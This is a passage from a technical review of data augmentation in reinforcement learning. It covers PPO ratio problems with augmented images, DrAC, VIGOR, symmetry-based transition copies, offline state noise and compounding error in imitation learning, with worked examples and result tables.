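PPO works in rounds. The agent first plays with its current policy, π_old. For each recorded action, the program then estimates the advantage Â(s, a), which is how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Finally, it updates the policy several times on the same batch. After the first update, the new policy π_θ is no longer the one that chose the actions, so the program weights each action by a ratio of probabilities:

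J(θ) = E [ (π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · Â(s, a) ], averaged over actions drawn from π_old

According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), these weights become extreme as the two policies move apart, and the variance of the estimate grows without bound. PPO therefore clips the ratio. Once the ratio is more than about 0.2 away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the action has no further effect on the update.

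RAD (Laskin and colleagues) in effect replaces the numerator of PPO's policy ratio with π_θ(a | f(s)), where f(s) is the augmented image. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this no longer estimates the right objective, because the agent chose its actions from the original image. The ratio should be 1 before the first update, when the old and new policies are the same network, but on an augmented image it can have almost any value.

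Suppose an agent has two buttons and has not yet learned to ignore colour:

| Button | Probability, original picture | Probability, recoloured picture | Correct ratio before any update | Ratio with the recoloured picture | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.375 | −1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.5 | +4 |

The correct estimate of J is 0.8 × 1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 × 4 = 0. With the recoloured picture, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.375 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3.5 × 4 = 2.5, so the policy appears to have improved although it has not changed.

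Clipping then causes the main harm. The good button's ratio is far above 1 and the bad button's is far below it, as if the policy had already moved a long way in the right direction. PPO therefore clips both actions, so the agent learns nothing from this image and still presses the bad button 80% of the time. If the advantages had the opposite signs, PPO would clip neither action, and the button with the high ratio would affect the update 3.5 times as strongly as it should.

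The figure of 2.5 estimates how well the policy would do if it acted on recoloured pictures, which the agent never does. Dividing by π_old(a | f(s)) would bring the ratio back to 1 at the start, but Raileanu and colleagues reject this too, because the recorded actions did not come from that distribution. Q-learning avoids this problem because it learns from what happened after an action and does not need the action's probability.

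### DrAC's two penalties

Raileanu and colleagues' method, DrAC (data-regularised actor-critic), computes PPO's objective on the original pictures only. The altered pictures enter through two penalties, one on the policy and one on the value function V, which predicts the reward still to come:

G_π = KL[ π_θ(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | f(s)) ]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − 0.1 (G_π + G_V)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. It is about 0.53 in the two-button example. The program treats the outputs for the original picture as fixed, so training moves the recoloured picture's probabilities from 0.3 and 0.7 towards 0.8 and 0.2. As in DrQ, this is right only if the alteration changes neither the best action nor the value.

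No single transformation works best everywhere. Of the eight that Raileanu and colleagues tried on the Procgen games, cropping was best in half the games, and colour changes, rotation or flipping in the others. Their automatic version, UCB-DrAC, chooses among them during training. Before each update it picks the transformation f with the highest value of

Q(f) + 0.1 √(log t / N(f))

where Q(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used f, N(f) is the number of times the program has chosen f, and t is the number of updates so far. Suppose that after 100 updates, cropping has an average of 8.00 from 80 uses and colour jitter 7.95 from 4 uses. Their totals are 8.02 and 8.06, so the program tries colour jitter again, because it knows less about it. In the game Dodgeball, the program settled on cropping early. In Ninja, it took 15 of the 25 million steps to settle on colour jitter.

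Raileanu and colleagues trained on 200 easy levels per game, with ten runs each. The table gives mean scores over all 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPO trained directly on altered pictures (RAD), best transformation per game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, penalty on the value function only | 108 | 115 |
| DrAC, penalty on the policy only | 118 | 127 |
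| DrAC, best transformation per game | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, transformation chosen at random | 100 | 103 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |

All the agents trained for the same 25 million steps, so UCB-DrAC improved both generalisation and the score on the training levels without extra experience. The median training score over the games rose by only 2%, but the change varied by game. The score rose from 6.0 to 11.1 in Plunder and fell from 8.5 to 8.2 in BossFight. The results in the rows with the best transformation per game are somewhat inflated, because Raileanu and colleagues picked those transformations by their scores on unseen levels. UCB-DrAC did as well without using those scores.

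RAD beat plain PPO on average, so the incorrect ratio does not always cause harm. A crop probably changes the network's output too little to push the ratio far from 1. With greyscale or random convolution, RAD did worse than plain PPO in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, while DrAC matched or beat plain PPO.

### The same failure in large robot models

In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) ran into a much more severe version of this failure. They used PPO to improve two large pretrained vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each model trained on ten simulated table-top tasks for up to 300 rounds of 512 episodes. They then tested the models on 1,662 variants with different textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or image noise.

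| Where π0.5 received pictures blended with random photographs | Success on training tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 93.2% | 73.9% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Actor only (stopped after 100 rounds) | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| Critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% |

GR00T N1.5 also collapsed whenever its actor trained on altered pictures. With augmentation in the critic only, blended photographs left its success on altered tasks at 66.0%, and random shifts raised it to 76.0%. Grooten and Vanschoren think the altered pictures made PPO clip too many updates, an explanation that fits the two-button example. Augmenting only the critic avoids the problem because the critic's estimates do not enter the ratio that PPO clips.

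Almuzairee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with SADA, whose actor had to train on augmented images to handle rotation. The difference probably comes from the algorithm. SADA's actor proposes a new action for the augmented image and the critic scores it, so the update does not use the probability of a recorded action. Grooten and Vanschoren's comparison does not include DrAC's policy penalty, which might let a large model's actor learn from augmented images without disturbing the probability ratio.

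Each configuration had only one training run. Total collapse in both models is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the 7.8-point gain for π0.5 is less certain. When one trained model was tested twice to measure noise, its score changed by only 0.06 points, but this does not show how much two training runs would differ.

### When to augment

UCB-DrAC evaluates a transformation by the agent's returns on the training levels, so it cannot detect one that helps only in unfamiliar conditions. It also always applies some transformation. Ko and Ok (2022) examined whether augmentation has to happen during training in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

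They separate augmentation from PPO by distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs. The program saves a copy of the agent, then trains the agent to match the copy's output for the original image, both when it sees that image and when it sees an altered version. Including the original image matters once PPO has stopped, because an agent could satisfy DrAC's penalties by giving the same output for every image, and PPO's objective would no longer prevent this.

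Ko and Ok trained agents on 200 Procgen levels with a single background and tested them on the same levels with new backgrounds and on new levels. One version alternated PPO and distillation throughout training. The other trained with PPO alone and spent only 0.5 million steps on distillation at the end. The table shows averages over seven games for random convolution and six for cropping, with five runs each and PPO's score set to 1:

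| Transformation | Method | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | DrAC | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Random convolution | Distillation throughout | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Random convolution | Distillation at the end | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Random crop | DrAC | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Random crop | Distillation throughout | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Random crop | Distillation at the end | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

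Applying random convolution throughout training slowed learning and lowered the training score by 12%. Postponing it reduced the drop to 2% and gave better results on new backgrounds. Cropping sped up learning, so postponing it lost most of the benefit. Random convolution lowered the score on new levels under all three methods, and cropping did not help with new backgrounds.

Augmenting only at the start does not work well either. In the game Heist, agents that used crops for the first 5 million steps stopped improving on new levels soon after the crops ended, while agents that started using crops at 20 million steps improved on new levels almost at once. In supervised learning, a short early period of augmentation can be enough. Ko and Ok attribute the difference to the changing data and objective in reinforcement learning, which make the agent forget what it learned from augmentation.

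Their automatic schedule lets the program choose no augmentation during training, then distils all the transformations at the end. In Heist it learned to leave the pictures alone, and the choice mattered a great deal:

| Method in Heist | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.20 | 5.18 | 4.13 |
| DrAC with random colour and crops throughout | 3.53 | 3.58 | 3.07 |
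| Automatic schedule | 9.45 | 7.86 | 5.74 |

DrAC scored 3.07 on new levels, about the same as random play in Keshari's tests (3.15). Someone who had tested only DrAC with both transformations could have concluded that robustness in Heist required a very large sacrifice, but most of the loss came from the timing of the augmentation. The improvement on new levels is less certain than the others because PPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 1.39.

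### How one encoding error spreads through a plan

An agent with a world model learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to choose among them. TD-MPC2 has an encoder that turns recent pictures into a list of numbers z, called a latent state, and a dynamics model d that predicts the next one:

z_{t+1} ≈ d(z_t, a_t)

Other networks predict the reward and the Q-value from z. To choose an action, the agent simulates 512 sequences of three actions, scores them by their predicted rewards and Q-values, refines the best ones over six rounds, and takes only the first action of the resulting sequence. It then plans again from the next image.

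*VIGOR* argues that world-model agents are especially fragile. An unfamiliar background produces an inaccurate encoding z, which then enters a dynamics model that has never trained on anything like it. Each prediction is the input to the next, so the error can grow. For example, if the encoding is off by 0.1 and the dynamics model multiplies any error by 1.5 at each step, the error is 0.34 after three steps and 5.8 after ten. A Q-learning agent without a model makes the encoding error only once per decision.

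The growth depends on the model. If each step instead multiplied the error by 0.8, the error would shrink to 0.05 after three steps. Whether a trained model amplifies or damps errors therefore has to be measured, and training can influence it.

### How VIGOR trains its model

VIGOR keeps TD-MPC2's planner and changes how the model learns. For each batch of recorded sequences, the program does the following:

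1. It shifts every picture by up to four pixels. In a random half of the batch, it also blends the first picture of each sequence in equal parts with an unrelated photograph.
2. The encoder turns these first pictures into starting latent states. From each one, the dynamics model predicts the following states, using the actions the agent really took.
3. The program compares every predicted state with the encoding of the picture that really followed, which it has only shifted.

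The loss at each step of the prediction is

L_DC = ‖ ẑ_{t+1} − z^w_{t+1} ‖²

where ẑ is the predicted state and z^w is the encoding of the shifted picture, which the program treats as fixed. To keep this loss low, the model must predict the same future whether or not a photograph covers the first picture. Like SVEA, VIGOR thus mixes mild and strong changes in the input but keeps strong changes out of the target. It applies the idea to predicted states, whereas SVEA applies it to Q-values.

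This training can distort the encoder, which also supplies the reward predictions, the Q-values and the planner. VIGOR therefore adds an encoder loss of the same form as SODA's:

L_ES = ‖ z^ws/‖z^ws‖ − z^w/‖z^w‖ ‖²

where z^ws and z^w are the encodings of one picture with and without the blended photograph.

### How well VIGOR generalises

The researchers trained every agent in plain scenes and tested it under unfamiliar colours, video backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four from Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten seeds per method. These are some of the mean returns:

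| Method | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 (no world model, small shifts only) | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| DreamerV3 (another world-model agent) | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| Dr. G | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| SVEA | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

SRM removes random bands of fine or coarse detail from the images. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) introduced Dr. G, an earlier world-model method for the same problem. Dr. G trains on two altered views of every image.

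VIGOR outscores SRM by 3.4% on the Control Suite and 43.6% on Robosuite. The task that contributes most to the Robosuite lead is fitting a peg into a hole, where VIGOR scored 332.6 and SRM 239.1. By the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, the Robosuite lead is 16%, and the confidence intervals overlap. All the methods did badly when the camera was rotated, which none of them had trained for.

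An ablation on two tasks per benchmark tested the half-batch split:

| Pictures used in training | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 83% of VIGOR's score | 47% |
| Photographs blended into the whole batch, no shifts | 48% | 62% |
| Shifts and photographs on the whole batch | 62% | 79% |
| Shifts on the whole batch, photographs on half (VIGOR) | 100% | 100% |

Part of the drop to 48% came from leaving out the small shifts, not from blending photographs into every picture. With shifts the figure is 62%, still a large loss. The scores behind these percentages, 399 and 516, had standard deviations of 412 and 370, so some agents probably learned almost nothing while others did well. More photographs helped on Robosuite and fewer helped on the Control Suite, but an even split was best on both.

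Another ablation is relevant to the compounding argument. VIGOR's score fell to 89% on the Control Suite and 46% on Robosuite without the loss on predicted states, but only to 93% and 88% without the encoder loss. Training the dynamics model to tolerate altered images therefore matters more than aligning the encodings, at least on the harder benchmark.

This doesn't show that errors grow from step to step, which would require measuring the prediction error at each step. DrQ-v2 has no model in which errors could compound, yet it scores almost the same as TD-MPC2 under visual changes. If compounding were the main cause of failure, TD-MPC2 should have scored much worse, unless it started from a considerably better score in the plain scenes. The dynamics loss may help largely because it trains the model on altered inputs.

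### What VIGOR's robustness costs

To test learning from little data, the researchers also trained every method on the Control Suite for 100,000 steps, a tenth of the usual budget. In the plain training scenes, TD-MPC2 scored about 0.80 on a scale adjusted for each task, VIGOR 0.78, DreamerV3 0.61 and SVEA 0.56. Under visual changes, VIGOR scored highest and TD-MPC2 ranked in the middle.

Comparing TD-MPC2 with VIGOR is more informative about the trade-off than ranking all the methods, because the two share their planner and most of their training. VIGOR scored about 0.02 lower in the training scene and generalised far better. If the score rose at a steady rate, that gap would equal about 2,500 of the 100,000 steps, or more if learning had begun to level off. Blending photographs into every picture caused large drops in score, so the loss in performance seems to depend much more on how augmentation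 is used in training than on robustness itself.

With the full budget, VIGOR needed 422 episodes on the Control Suite to reach 75% of TD-MPC2's final return, while the next fastest method, DreamerV3, needed 553. On Robosuite, VIGOR needed 740 episodes and DrQ-v2 needed 1,365. These counts leave out TD-MPC2, so they do not measure how much extra experience robustness required.

Computing time is a clearer drawback. On the same GPU, TD-MPC2 led VIGOR by as much as 0.37 on the adjusted scale after three to four hours, and by 0.17 on average over the first 24 hours. The researchers attribute the delay mainly to loading and blending the photographs.

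VIGOR's small loss of sample efficiency may also depend on the agent it modifies. Adding it to DreamerV3 raised mean returns under visual changes from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite. But on two of the ten tasks, making a two-legged figure run and opening a door, VIGOR improved generalisation while noticeably lowering DreamerV3's final returns in the training scene, at least with settings that the researchers had not adjusted for DreamerV3.

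## Augmented transitions in place of collected experience

Recolouring an image changes how a state looks. A program can also change the state itself, for instance by moving the robot to another part of the room, and then adjust the action, reward and next state to match. If the physics is the same in the new place, this produces a correct new transition without another environment step.

Data augmentation reduces the number of samples an agent needs by adding knowledge that the data do not contain. The person who writes the transformation already knows that a shift or reflection leaves the physics unchanged, which the agent would otherwise have to learn from experience. The method therefore improves sample efficiency only to the extent that this knowledge is correct.

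### Moving a transition

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, call a transition (s, a, r, s′) valid if taking action a in state s can lead to s′ in the environment and would give reward r. A transformation is dynamics-invariant if it turns every valid transition into another valid one.

Their simplest task, Goal2D, shows how this works. An agent moves around an empty square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. It chooses a direction θ and a step length ℓ of at most 1, and its position changes by

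x′ = x + 0.05 ℓ cos θ,  y′ = y + 0.05 ℓ sin θ

The reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the goal and −0.1 otherwise. One invented transition gives two more:

| | Agent before | Action | Agent after | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | (0.20, 0.30) | Full step right | (0.25, 0.30) | (0.80, 0.30) | −0.1 |
| Agent moved | (0.77, 0.30) | Full step right | (0.82, 0.30) | (0.80, 0.30) | 1 |
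| Agent and goal rotated by 90° | (−0.30, 0.20) | Full step up | (−0.30, 0.25) | (−0.30, 0.80) | −0.1 |

The agent's step size does not depend on its position, so the same step is possible anywhere in the square. Moving the agent can change the reward, so the program needs the reward rule to recompute it. Rotating the scene requires rotating the action too, just as mirroring a driving scene requires swapping left and right.

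Mirror images work in the same way. In *Reflex*, Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cart balancing a pole, where the program reverses the signs of the pole's angle, its angular velocity, the cart's velocity and the force on the cart. For a two-legged robot, it also swaps the readings of the left and right legs. They prove that if the symmetry is exact, at least one optimal policy is symmetric, so imposing symmetry on the agent does not lower the best return it can achieve.

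Corrado and Hanna store the copies in a replay buffer, which requires an off-policy algorithm because the current policy did not choose the copied actions. For PPO, Zhen and colleagues instead add two penalties much like DrAC's, except that the policy should take the mirrored action in the mirrored state, not the original action.

### When the copy is false

Suppose the square has a wall at x = 0.50, and the program moves the recorded step to start at (0.48, 0.30). The copy then ends at (0.53, 0.30), on the far side of the wall, although the wall would have stopped the real agent. If the goal is on that side, Q-learning gives this impossible shortcut a high value, and bootstrapping spreads the error to the states that lead there. An agent that is still collecting data may eventually run into the wall and correct the estimate, but one that learns only from recordings cannot.

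Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, studied this problem in a grid world where the state lists the positions of the agent and the goal but not the obstacles. They used networks with built-in rotational symmetry rather than copied transitions, but the false assumption is the same. With rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that

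largest error in Q ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) · max over (s, a) of [ ε_R + 2γ ε_P / (1 − γ) ]

ε_R and ε_P measure how far the true rewards and next states are from their averages over all rotations, so the error at one state can affect values everywhere. The bound is very loose. If an obstacle blocks a move in one of four rotated positions, ε_P is 0.75 there, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 135, although no two Q-values can differ by more than 20.

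In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the strictly symmetric agent did as well as any when there were no obstacles. As they added obstacles, its returns fell much faster than those of the other agents, including one with no symmetry. Their method trains two predictors of the next state, one symmetric and one unconstrained, and stops using the symmetry wherever the two disagree strongly. It earned the highest returns at every number of obstacles.

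Results on simulated robots also depended on how well the symmetry held. In Swimmer, where the symmetry is nearly exact, strictly enforcing it gave one of the highest final returns. On a robot arm that had to reach a position and orientation, strict enforcement led to unstable training or collapse. The selective method needs extra computation and improves little on ordinary reinforcement learning where the symmetry fails almost everywhere.

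Gravity is the most common reason for such a failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Euclidean Data Augmentation for State-Based Continuous Control* (Luo, Chen and Zhang, 2024) therefore rotates simulated robots only about the vertical axis. It also describes each robot by the positions and velocities of its limbs instead of its joint angles, because joint angles stay the same when the whole robot turns, so rotating them produces no new data. With limb-based states and rotated copies, a three-dimensional hopping robot scored more than 200 after 2 million steps, compared with less than 40 for the standard algorithm. The new state description accounts for some of that gain.

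Even a symmetry that seems obvious may not hold. In the MuJoCo simulator's two-legged walker, Corrado and Hanna found a friction value of 1.9 for the left foot and 0.9 for the right, probably because of a typing error. They had to edit the robot's description before mirrored transitions became valid. Reversing a transition in time is riskier, because a sliding block slows down through friction but never speeds up by itself. *RESTA* (2026), a method for augmenting robot demonstrations, cites earlier work that keeps only the transitions whose reversal fits the dynamics.

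Another option is to learn the transformation from data. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a pair of transformations, one for states and one for actions, and adds the transformed transitions to the replay buffer with the reward unchanged. If the learned symmetry is only approximate, the transformed transitions contain errors, and the paper bounds their effect in terms of the mismatch in dynamics and reward. Learning the symmetry also takes data, which offsets part of the saving in collected experience.

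### Copies against real experience

According to *SymmGrid* (2026), an earlier method that added reflected copies of robot-arm transitions was 3 to 13 times as sample-efficient as hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts with goals the robot happened to reach. But an agent that uses such copies usually also trains on larger batches, so a simple comparison does not show whether the copies themselves caused the improvement.

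Corrado and Hanna compared augmentation with collecting more data in Goal2D. One agent added a translated copy of every real transition, which doubled its data. Other agents instead used their own policy to collect 2 or 8 times as many transitions between updates. Batch sizes and replay buffers grew in proportion to the data, so every agent made the same number of updates and reused each transition equally often. In a separate test, larger batches without extra data made learning worse, so batch size could not explain a gain.

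Over 50 seeds, the agent with translated copies learned faster than the agent with twice as much real experience. It did nearly as well as the agent with 8 times as much real experience. Rotated copies also beat an equal amount of extra real data.

This result comes from a toy task, but Corrado and Hanna also tested four simulated tasks with a Panda robot arm: pushing a block, sliding a puck, picking up and placing a block, and turning a block over. They copied each recorded transition with a new random goal, which is valid because the goal does not affect how the object moves. On the pushing task, these copies halved the environment steps needed. However, doubling the real data generally did as well as adding the copies, or better. A copy was therefore at most about as useful as a real transition, but it took no environment steps to collect.

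### What makes a copy useful

Corrado and Hanna examined three possible reasons for the gains. Copies may show the agent states and actions it would not have reached (coverage), contain more rewards, or give each update fresher data.

One experiment separated the effect of coverage from that of rewards by using augmented copies that never contained a reward. On the sliding, placing and turning tasks, these worked as well as ordinary copies, so coverage explained the whole gain. In Goal2D and on the pushing task they helped, but less than ordinary copies. Coverage probably matters so much because an untrained agent stays close to where it started. In Goal2D it moves at most 0.05 units per step in a square 2 units wide, while translation spreads its experience over the whole square.

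Corrado and Hanna then varied the share of augmented copies that had a reward and found that a small share was enough. On the pushing task, 5% worked best, and very large shares slowed learning because they misrepresented how often the agent succeeds.

The number of distinct copies strongly affected learning, even with the ratio of augmented to real transitions in each update fixed at two to one. On the pick-and-place task, the agent learned nothing with two new copies per update and reached 100% success with 16. Increasing the share of augmented data in each update also often helped, but it took more computation and sometimes harmed learning, perhaps because the agent then trained mostly on data that its own policy had not produced.

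The same factors improved generalisation. Corrado and Hanna trained agents on goals in one quarter of the area and tested them over all of it. In Goal2D, translated copies, 5% of which had a reward, led to better generalisation than 8 times as much real experience. Some of this gain may have come directly from copies that placed the agent in the other three quarters. Even so, one source of knowledge improved both sample efficiency and generalisation.

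The study covers low-dimensional tasks with rare rewards. On four MuJoCo tasks with a reward at every step, generating more mirrored copies helped only slightly, and not at all for a simulated humanoid.

### Copies for contexts the agent never met

The copies so far belong to the environment the agent trained in. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses one training context to generate data for nearby ones, such as a slightly heavier cart. The method, context sample enhancement, approximates the effect of a small change in context by a straight line. Let c₀ be the training context, Δc the change, T the function that gives the next state, and R the reward. The program keeps the state and action and calculates

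new s′ = s′ + (∂T/∂c) Δc

new r = r + (∂R/∂c) Δc + (∂R/∂s′)(∂T/∂c) Δc

The last two terms of the reward are the direct effect of the context and its indirect effect through the changed next state.

A cart with mass 1 is moving at speed 1. A force of 2 acts on it for 0.1 seconds, so its new speed is 1 + 0.1 × 2/1 = 1.2. The derivative of the new speed with respect to mass is −0.2. For a mass of 1.1, the linear estimate of the new speed is 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.18, and the true speed is 1.182. If the reward is minus the squared distance from a target speed of 1.5, the estimated reward changes from −0.090 to −0.102, and the true reward for a mass of 1.1 is −0.101. For a mass of 2, the linear estimate of the speed is 1.0 and the true speed is 1.1, an error about 55 times as large as for a mass of 1.1.

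The method assumes that:

- the agent observes the context
- the next state and the reward contain no randomness
- both change smoothly with the context
- the derivatives are available for every transition.

Under these conditions, the error in the Q-function provably grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀. The proof also requires the discount factor γ to be below 1 / (‖DT‖ (1 + L)), or slightly lower still. Here ‖DT‖ measures how strongly the next state depends on the current state, action and context, and L measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its input. In most physical systems the next state is close to the current one, which makes ‖DT‖ about 1 or more. With γ = 0.99, as in most of the experiments, L would have to be about 0.01 or less, so the policy could hardly react to its input. The theorem explains why the method should work near c₀, but it probably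 does not cover the agents trained in the experiments.

The experiments compared three versions of SAC, or of a deep Q-network in the cart task. One used data from the training context only, one used context sample enhancement, and one used domain randomisation, which collected real data in nearby contexts. Each result averages 10 policies. Context sample enhancement usually came close to domain randomisation, and both usually beat the plain agent. On a pendulum that had to hold a given angle, both beat the plain agent when gravity or the target changed, and enhancement did much better than randomisation for some targets.

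The advantage did not extend to every distant context. The plain agent was best when the pendulum's mass rose above about 1.6, from 1.0 in training, and when the gravity acting on a cart and pole changed. The training perturbations were only 0.1 in size, which changes a gravity of 10 by at most 1%.

The tests on more complex simulated robots, a running cheetah and a four-legged ant, varied only the reward, such as the target speed or direction. They therefore do not test how well linearised dynamics work for such robots. In the direction task, the reward for moving is linear in the context, so the formula gives that reward exactly.

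Each task used the same training schedule for every method, so the agent generalised more widely without extra environment steps. The main saving, though, is that the agent needs only one training context. The method requires the derivatives to be known, and someone who has the equations of motion can often simulate the heavier cart directly. It would be most valuable where each variant is expensive to build or run. It cannot help with a Procgen level, because a random seed has no derivative, and it would need changes for a robot that cannot observe the friction of the block in its hand.

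### Small noise on recorded states

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded transitions. The agent may overestimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, and it cannot try them to correct its estimates. *S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021) makes two slightly altered copies of each recorded state and next state, which are lists of joint angles, velocities and similar readings. It keeps the action and reward unchanged and averages the Q-values and targets over the copies, as DrQ does with shifted images.

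Adding noise to states rests on a weaker assumption than symmetry does, namely that the same action still suits the slightly changed state and earns about the same reward. The noisy copies are not valid transitions in Corrado and Hanna's sense. Suppose a joint turns at 1 radian per second, and readings 0.01 seconds apart give angles of 0.500 and 0.510 radians. Noise of the size that Sinha and colleagues use, 0.0003, might change these to 0.5003 and 0.5097, which would fit a speed of 0.94 radians per second. Noise of 0.01 could swap the two angles, so the joint would seem to turn backwards.

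For agents that collect their own data, Luo and colleagues report that such noise brings little improvement and sometimes does harm. Sinha and colleagues' offline results are much better. They added seven transformations to conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data, and averaged the scores over 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking, hopping and running:

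| Change to the recorded state | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 60.6 |
| Uniform noise | 59.7 |
| Multiplying by a random factor | 51.6 |
| Setting one reading to zero | 45.3 |
| Swapping two readings of the same kind | 47.7 |
| Blending with the next state | 56.7 |
| Small change in the direction that most affects the Q-function's error | 61.6 |

The transformations that erase or swap readings break the assumption most clearly, and they scored below the plain algorithm. The plain algorithm's score comes from an earlier publication, so part of the difference may be due to implementation. Yadgaroff and colleagues later used several of these transformations for imitation learning.

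The size of the change matters as much as its kind. These are average success rates on five simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, where the plain algorithm succeeded in 39% of attempts:

| Size setting | Gaussian noise | Change in the most sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 52% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 32% | 32% |

Both transformations helped when small, but at the largest setting both left the agent worse off than no augmentation. Two standard ways of preventing overfitting did not help. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, reduced success to 31%, and penalising large weights left it at 39%. The benefit therefore seems to come specifically from giving neighbouring states similar values.

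Sinha and colleagues also trained agents on random samples of 5%, 10% and 25% of the recordings. On the hopping and walking tasks, the agent with Gaussian noise did best at every sample size, so the noise helped when data were scarce. The recordings came from the same environments in which the agents were tested, so the results concern unfamiliar states, not unfamiliar contexts.

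## Generalising from few demonstrations in imitation learning

The noise Sinha and colleagues used helped agents that had only recordings to learn from, and an imitation learner is in much the same position. Several studies have counted the demonstrations real robots need, to see whether generalising more widely requires more of them.

### How small errors compound

The behavioural cloning objective is the average of log π_θ(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, so a recorded action contributes −0.11 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9 and −0.69 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5. States that the demonstrator never visited contribute nothing. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the kerb.

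Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and in the demonstrator's states the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the clone's expected total cost and J(π*) the demonstrator's. The square appears because a mistake at one step can leave the agent in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a clone that never recovers from a mistake wastes about 5 steps per episode on average. A classifier with the same error rate on 100 unrelated pictures would make 0.1 mistakes. At 200 steps the figures are 20 and 0.2.

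Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent acts, the expert states what they would have done in each state the agent reached, and the agent retrains with these answers added to the data. The performance gap between agent and expert then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the agent's own states and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the gap if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows linearly in T. If a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs the expert to be available throughout training.

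Robots are harder still to train by imitation, because their actions are continuous and the clone is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the robot's own dynamics are stable. In the notation of *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), the error along the clone's own path over T steps can be C^T times its error on the demonstrations, for some C above 1. If C is 1.1, the factor is about 117 after 50 steps. If the error on the demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/n, for n demonstrations, cancelling that factor would take about 117 times as many.

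Zhang and colleagues prove that two common practices avoid this growth. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses a sequence of actions and executes it without observing the state in between. Chunking works where disturbances die out by themselves, as when a low-level controller pulls a robot arm towards each commanded position. The instability comes from an imperfect policy reacting to its own errors, and chunking makes it react less often.

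Where disturbances do not die out, no learning algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error from ordinary demonstrations in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change. The collector adds random noise to the expert's actions during the task, and the recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations. Sinha and colleagues added noise after recording and kept the original actions, so their data did not capture the expert's response to it. On a simulated running cheetah, adding noise during the task improved the cloned policy about as much as methods that repeatedly query the expert. The proof requires an expert who can recover from small disturbances.

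These remedies keep the agent near the demonstrated states, but in a new room or with a new object the agent may start outside those states. The obvious solution is to record more demonstrations in these new settings.

### Augmenting 78 recordings of a game

Yadgaroff and colleagues tried to widen the coverage of their demonstrations without recording more. Their agent has to cross a simulated city, press a button and enter a building before the door closes. Its inputs include the direction to the goal and a map of the 125 cells around it, each labelled with the type of object there. People recorded 78 episodes (15,380 state-action pairs), alternating between two routes.

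The program altered the states and kept the recorded actions. It used six transformations, most of them familiar from S4RL:

| Transformation | Effect on the recorded state | Average success relative to no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Multiplies the continuous readings by a random factor | 1.27 |
| State mixup | Blends the state with the next one | 1.26 |
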